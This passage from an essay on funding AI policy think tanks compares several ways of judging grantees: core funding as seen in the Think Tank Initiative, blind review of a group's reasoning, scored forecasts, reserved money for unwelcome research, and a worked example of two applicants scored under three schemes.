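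Funders can also promise trust without providing it. In 2014 Britain's DFID introduced "Smart Rules" to give its staff more freedom. A later version listed 64 things that the official responsible for a program "must" do, including a yearly physical check of program assets. Honig concluded from informal conversations with 20 to 50 people that officials made little use of their new freedom because they expected blame if anything went wrong. An AI funder that invites bold work but questions every missed goal could make its grantees similarly cautious. By contrast, one aid donor in the Democratic Republic of Congo said that admitting failure would not affect its partners' funding.

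Honig's evidence from thousands of aid projects suggests that autonomy helps in unpredictable places, but it doesn't show whether written accounts would work for think tanks. Such accounts would favor good writers, and a group might easily convince a funder who shares its mistakes. Honest reviews also take time. Bressan and Hoxtell recommend analyzing failures as well as successes, but they found that think tanks have trouble getting funders to pay for evaluation.

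### What ten years of core funding did

Some of the most detailed evidence on core funding comes from the Think Tank Initiative, a program for think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America that ended in 2019. Its six donors included the Gates and Hewlett foundations and the British government. It had a budget of well over 200 million Canadian dollars and supported 43 think tanks in 20 countries (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)*, 2019). The donors intended the core grants to cover roughly 20% to 30% of each think tank's operating costs (On Think Tanks, *The external evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*, 2013).

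The evaluators held three rounds of interviews and studied 13 of the think tanks closely. They concluded that the core grants had done more good than the training and other support that came with them. Grantees said the money had let them set their own agendas, keep experienced staff and let young researchers study problems that politicians weren't yet discussing. Researchers at the Ethiopian Development Research Institute, for example, examined how poor pay and low morale among junior officials were undermining the government's development plans. The authorities agreed this mattered but doubted they could change it.

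Before it joined the program, the Makerere Institute of Social Research in Uganda mostly wrote what it called "how-to guides". It then moved toward historical and theoretical research. This suggests that the terms of a grant can change what researchers write, though the institute was describing its own earlier work. It is unclear whether the change was an improvement, since a struggling ministry might have preferred the guides.

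Christoplos and colleagues also assessed the quality of some of the research, which funders interested only in influence might not have done. They rated about half of the publications they read as good or better and the rest as acceptable. The most common weakness was poorly described methods. A few reports made claims that their data couldn't support, and one didn't mention that the think tank might have a stake in the subject. Grantees had introduced more peer review and closer supervision, but the evaluators couldn't trace improvements in rigor directly to the program.

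The evaluators' idea of quality was also open to question. They considered a report's credibility with its users the most important measure of its quality, so judging quality partly meant judging influence again. Yet their own view of how the think tanks had changed didn't generally match surveys of people in policy circles. They thought this might be because the respondents remembered older work or knew little about a think tank's specialty. If respondents were remembering older work, a funder who asks people about a group may learn more about its past work than its current work.

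Nobody knows what would have happened without the grants. Taylor (2022), who managed the program in its second phase, says in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* that the funders discussed this at length but thought it unrealistic to study the applicants they had rejected. The winners had come through an open competition, so many might have improved anyway. Some directors feared that the evaluation would damage their reputation and funding, which gave them a reason to describe their progress favorably.

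The evaluators found no sign that a long period of core funding consistently left think tanks able to manage without it. When the program ended, some went back to relying on consultancy work, and one grantee said "our suit became too large". Core funding also still required someone to decide who deserved the money, since grantees had to reapply halfway through.

### Paying for sound reasoning

A funder could have some reviewers assess a group's reasoning and others assess its influence. Those assessing the reasoning would read the group's main reports without being told who had cited them, and say whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. A group could then no longer hide weak analysis behind a long list of briefings. If four reviewers charged $2,000 each to assess the reasoning, their review would cost less than 2% of a $500,000 grant.

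Parts of this already exist. GovAI had specialists and forecasters review its report on bioterrorism, and Britain's research assessment grades research and impact separately. But experts can find a bad argument more easily than they can tell whether a plausible forecast about AI is true. They may also prefer a long academic paper to a two-page memo that would be more useful to an official. A careful report on a trivial question could score very well, so reviewers would need to rate the importance of the question too.

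Manheim notes that peer ratings can lead people to curry favor, or to attack one another when they are competing for the same money. A funder could reduce these problems by including reviewers who don't want grants and at least one who disagrees with the group's conclusion. No study seems to have tested whether AI policy groups would produce better analysis under such a system.

### Scored forecasts

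Funders can judge forecasts partly by what happens. Suppose a think tank privately believes there is a 70% chance that a leading AI company will, within a year, break a promise to test its models, but would rather tell a friendly ministry 40%. Its funder could set a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's error. For an honest forecast of 0.7, the penalty would be 0.3², or 0.09, if the company broke its promise and 0.7², or 0.49, if it didn't. Based on the think tank's own belief, the average penalty would be 0.21. Saying 40% would raise that average to 0.30, so the rule rewards people for saying what they think.

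It works much less well for rare disasters. In GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, ten years would probably pass without an epidemic even if the higher estimate of the risk was right. The group that gave the accurate warning would then receive a larger penalty than one that told everybody not to worry.

A forecast about what a law would achieve is also hard to score if the law never passes. Groups that can choose their own questions may pick easy ones. Scoring forecasts is most useful for questions that are settled within a few years, such as whether companies obey a reporting rule. Longview already makes numerical predictions about its grants, but they concern how the grants turn out, and a group could meet every prediction about its influence and still be wrong about AI.

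A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they would prevent, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points would earn 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe still thinks rough numbers would be better than none. Such numbers might help staff notice when their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but nobody could tell from the results who had been right.

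### Money for unwelcome findings

A funder could also reserve part of its budget for research that might upset officials, AI companies or the funder itself, since such work is hard to fund when grants depend on measured influence. But if the reserved grants required an unwelcome conclusion, researchers would have a reason to reach one whatever the evidence showed.

It would be safer for funders to choose studies by the question they ask, and to guarantee payment and publication before anyone knows the answer. One such question is whether voluntary safety commitments work. The survey of British government contracts gives some indirect support for this approach, because researchers who had set their own questions were more often critical.

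Someone would still have to decide which questions were unwelcome, and a funder might choose ones that embarrassed others but not itself. A panel that included the funder's critics could help. In its open call, Coefficient Giving already invited research arguing that a current policy proposal was unwise, though it did not set aside a fixed sum for this.

### Two applicants under three schemes

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Two groups each ask for $500,000, and the funder can afford only one. In the past two years, Group A has given 120 briefings on adding a few AI questions to an accident form that companies already file. Two regulators have adopted its recommendations, and its analysis is adequate but thin. Group B has a sound analysis showing that governments should license AI developers, an idea that officials and companies dislike. It has given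 eight briefings, and nobody has adopted its proposal.

The funder might start with a rubric that includes the quality checks Green-Lowe recommends.

| Criterion | Maximum | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings, one point for every four | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Adopted recommendations, 15 points each | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Quality of the briefings | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Quality of the analysis | 20 | 10 | 18 |
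| Total | 100 | 82 | 36 |

Group A wins by 46 points. Even with full marks for quality, Group B would total only 42 and still lose. If the other three criteria kept their relative weights, quality would have to count for about 63 points instead of 20 before Group B came out ahead. The funder could overrule the result, but it would be awkward to explain that decision to a donor given the size of the gap.

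Under a scheme based on trained judgment, three experienced evaluators might rate each organization out of 100. If they gave Group A 75, 70 and 50, and Group B 45, 60 and 85, Group A would narrowly win with an average of 65 to Group B's 63. But if the first evaluator stepped aside because of past work with Group A's director, the averages would be 60 for Group A and 72.5 for Group B, and Group B would win.

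A third scheme could require at least five serious briefings, which both groups have given, and then ask outside experts to score only the proposal. They might give up to 60 points for sound reasoning and up to 40 for the good the proposal would do if adopted. Group A might get 30 and 8, for a total of 38, and Group B might get 54 and 32, for a total of 86. But the scores wouldn't reflect whether anyone is likely to adopt licensing, so a funder that used this scheme for every grant might end up with excellent reports that nobody in government read.

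The funder could also split the money, with one budget for groups that get proposals adopted and another for analysis. This would fit Teles and Schmitt's advice to spread bets, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep easily measured tasks separate from the rest. Group A and Group B would no longer compete with each other, but someone would still have to decide the size of each budget.
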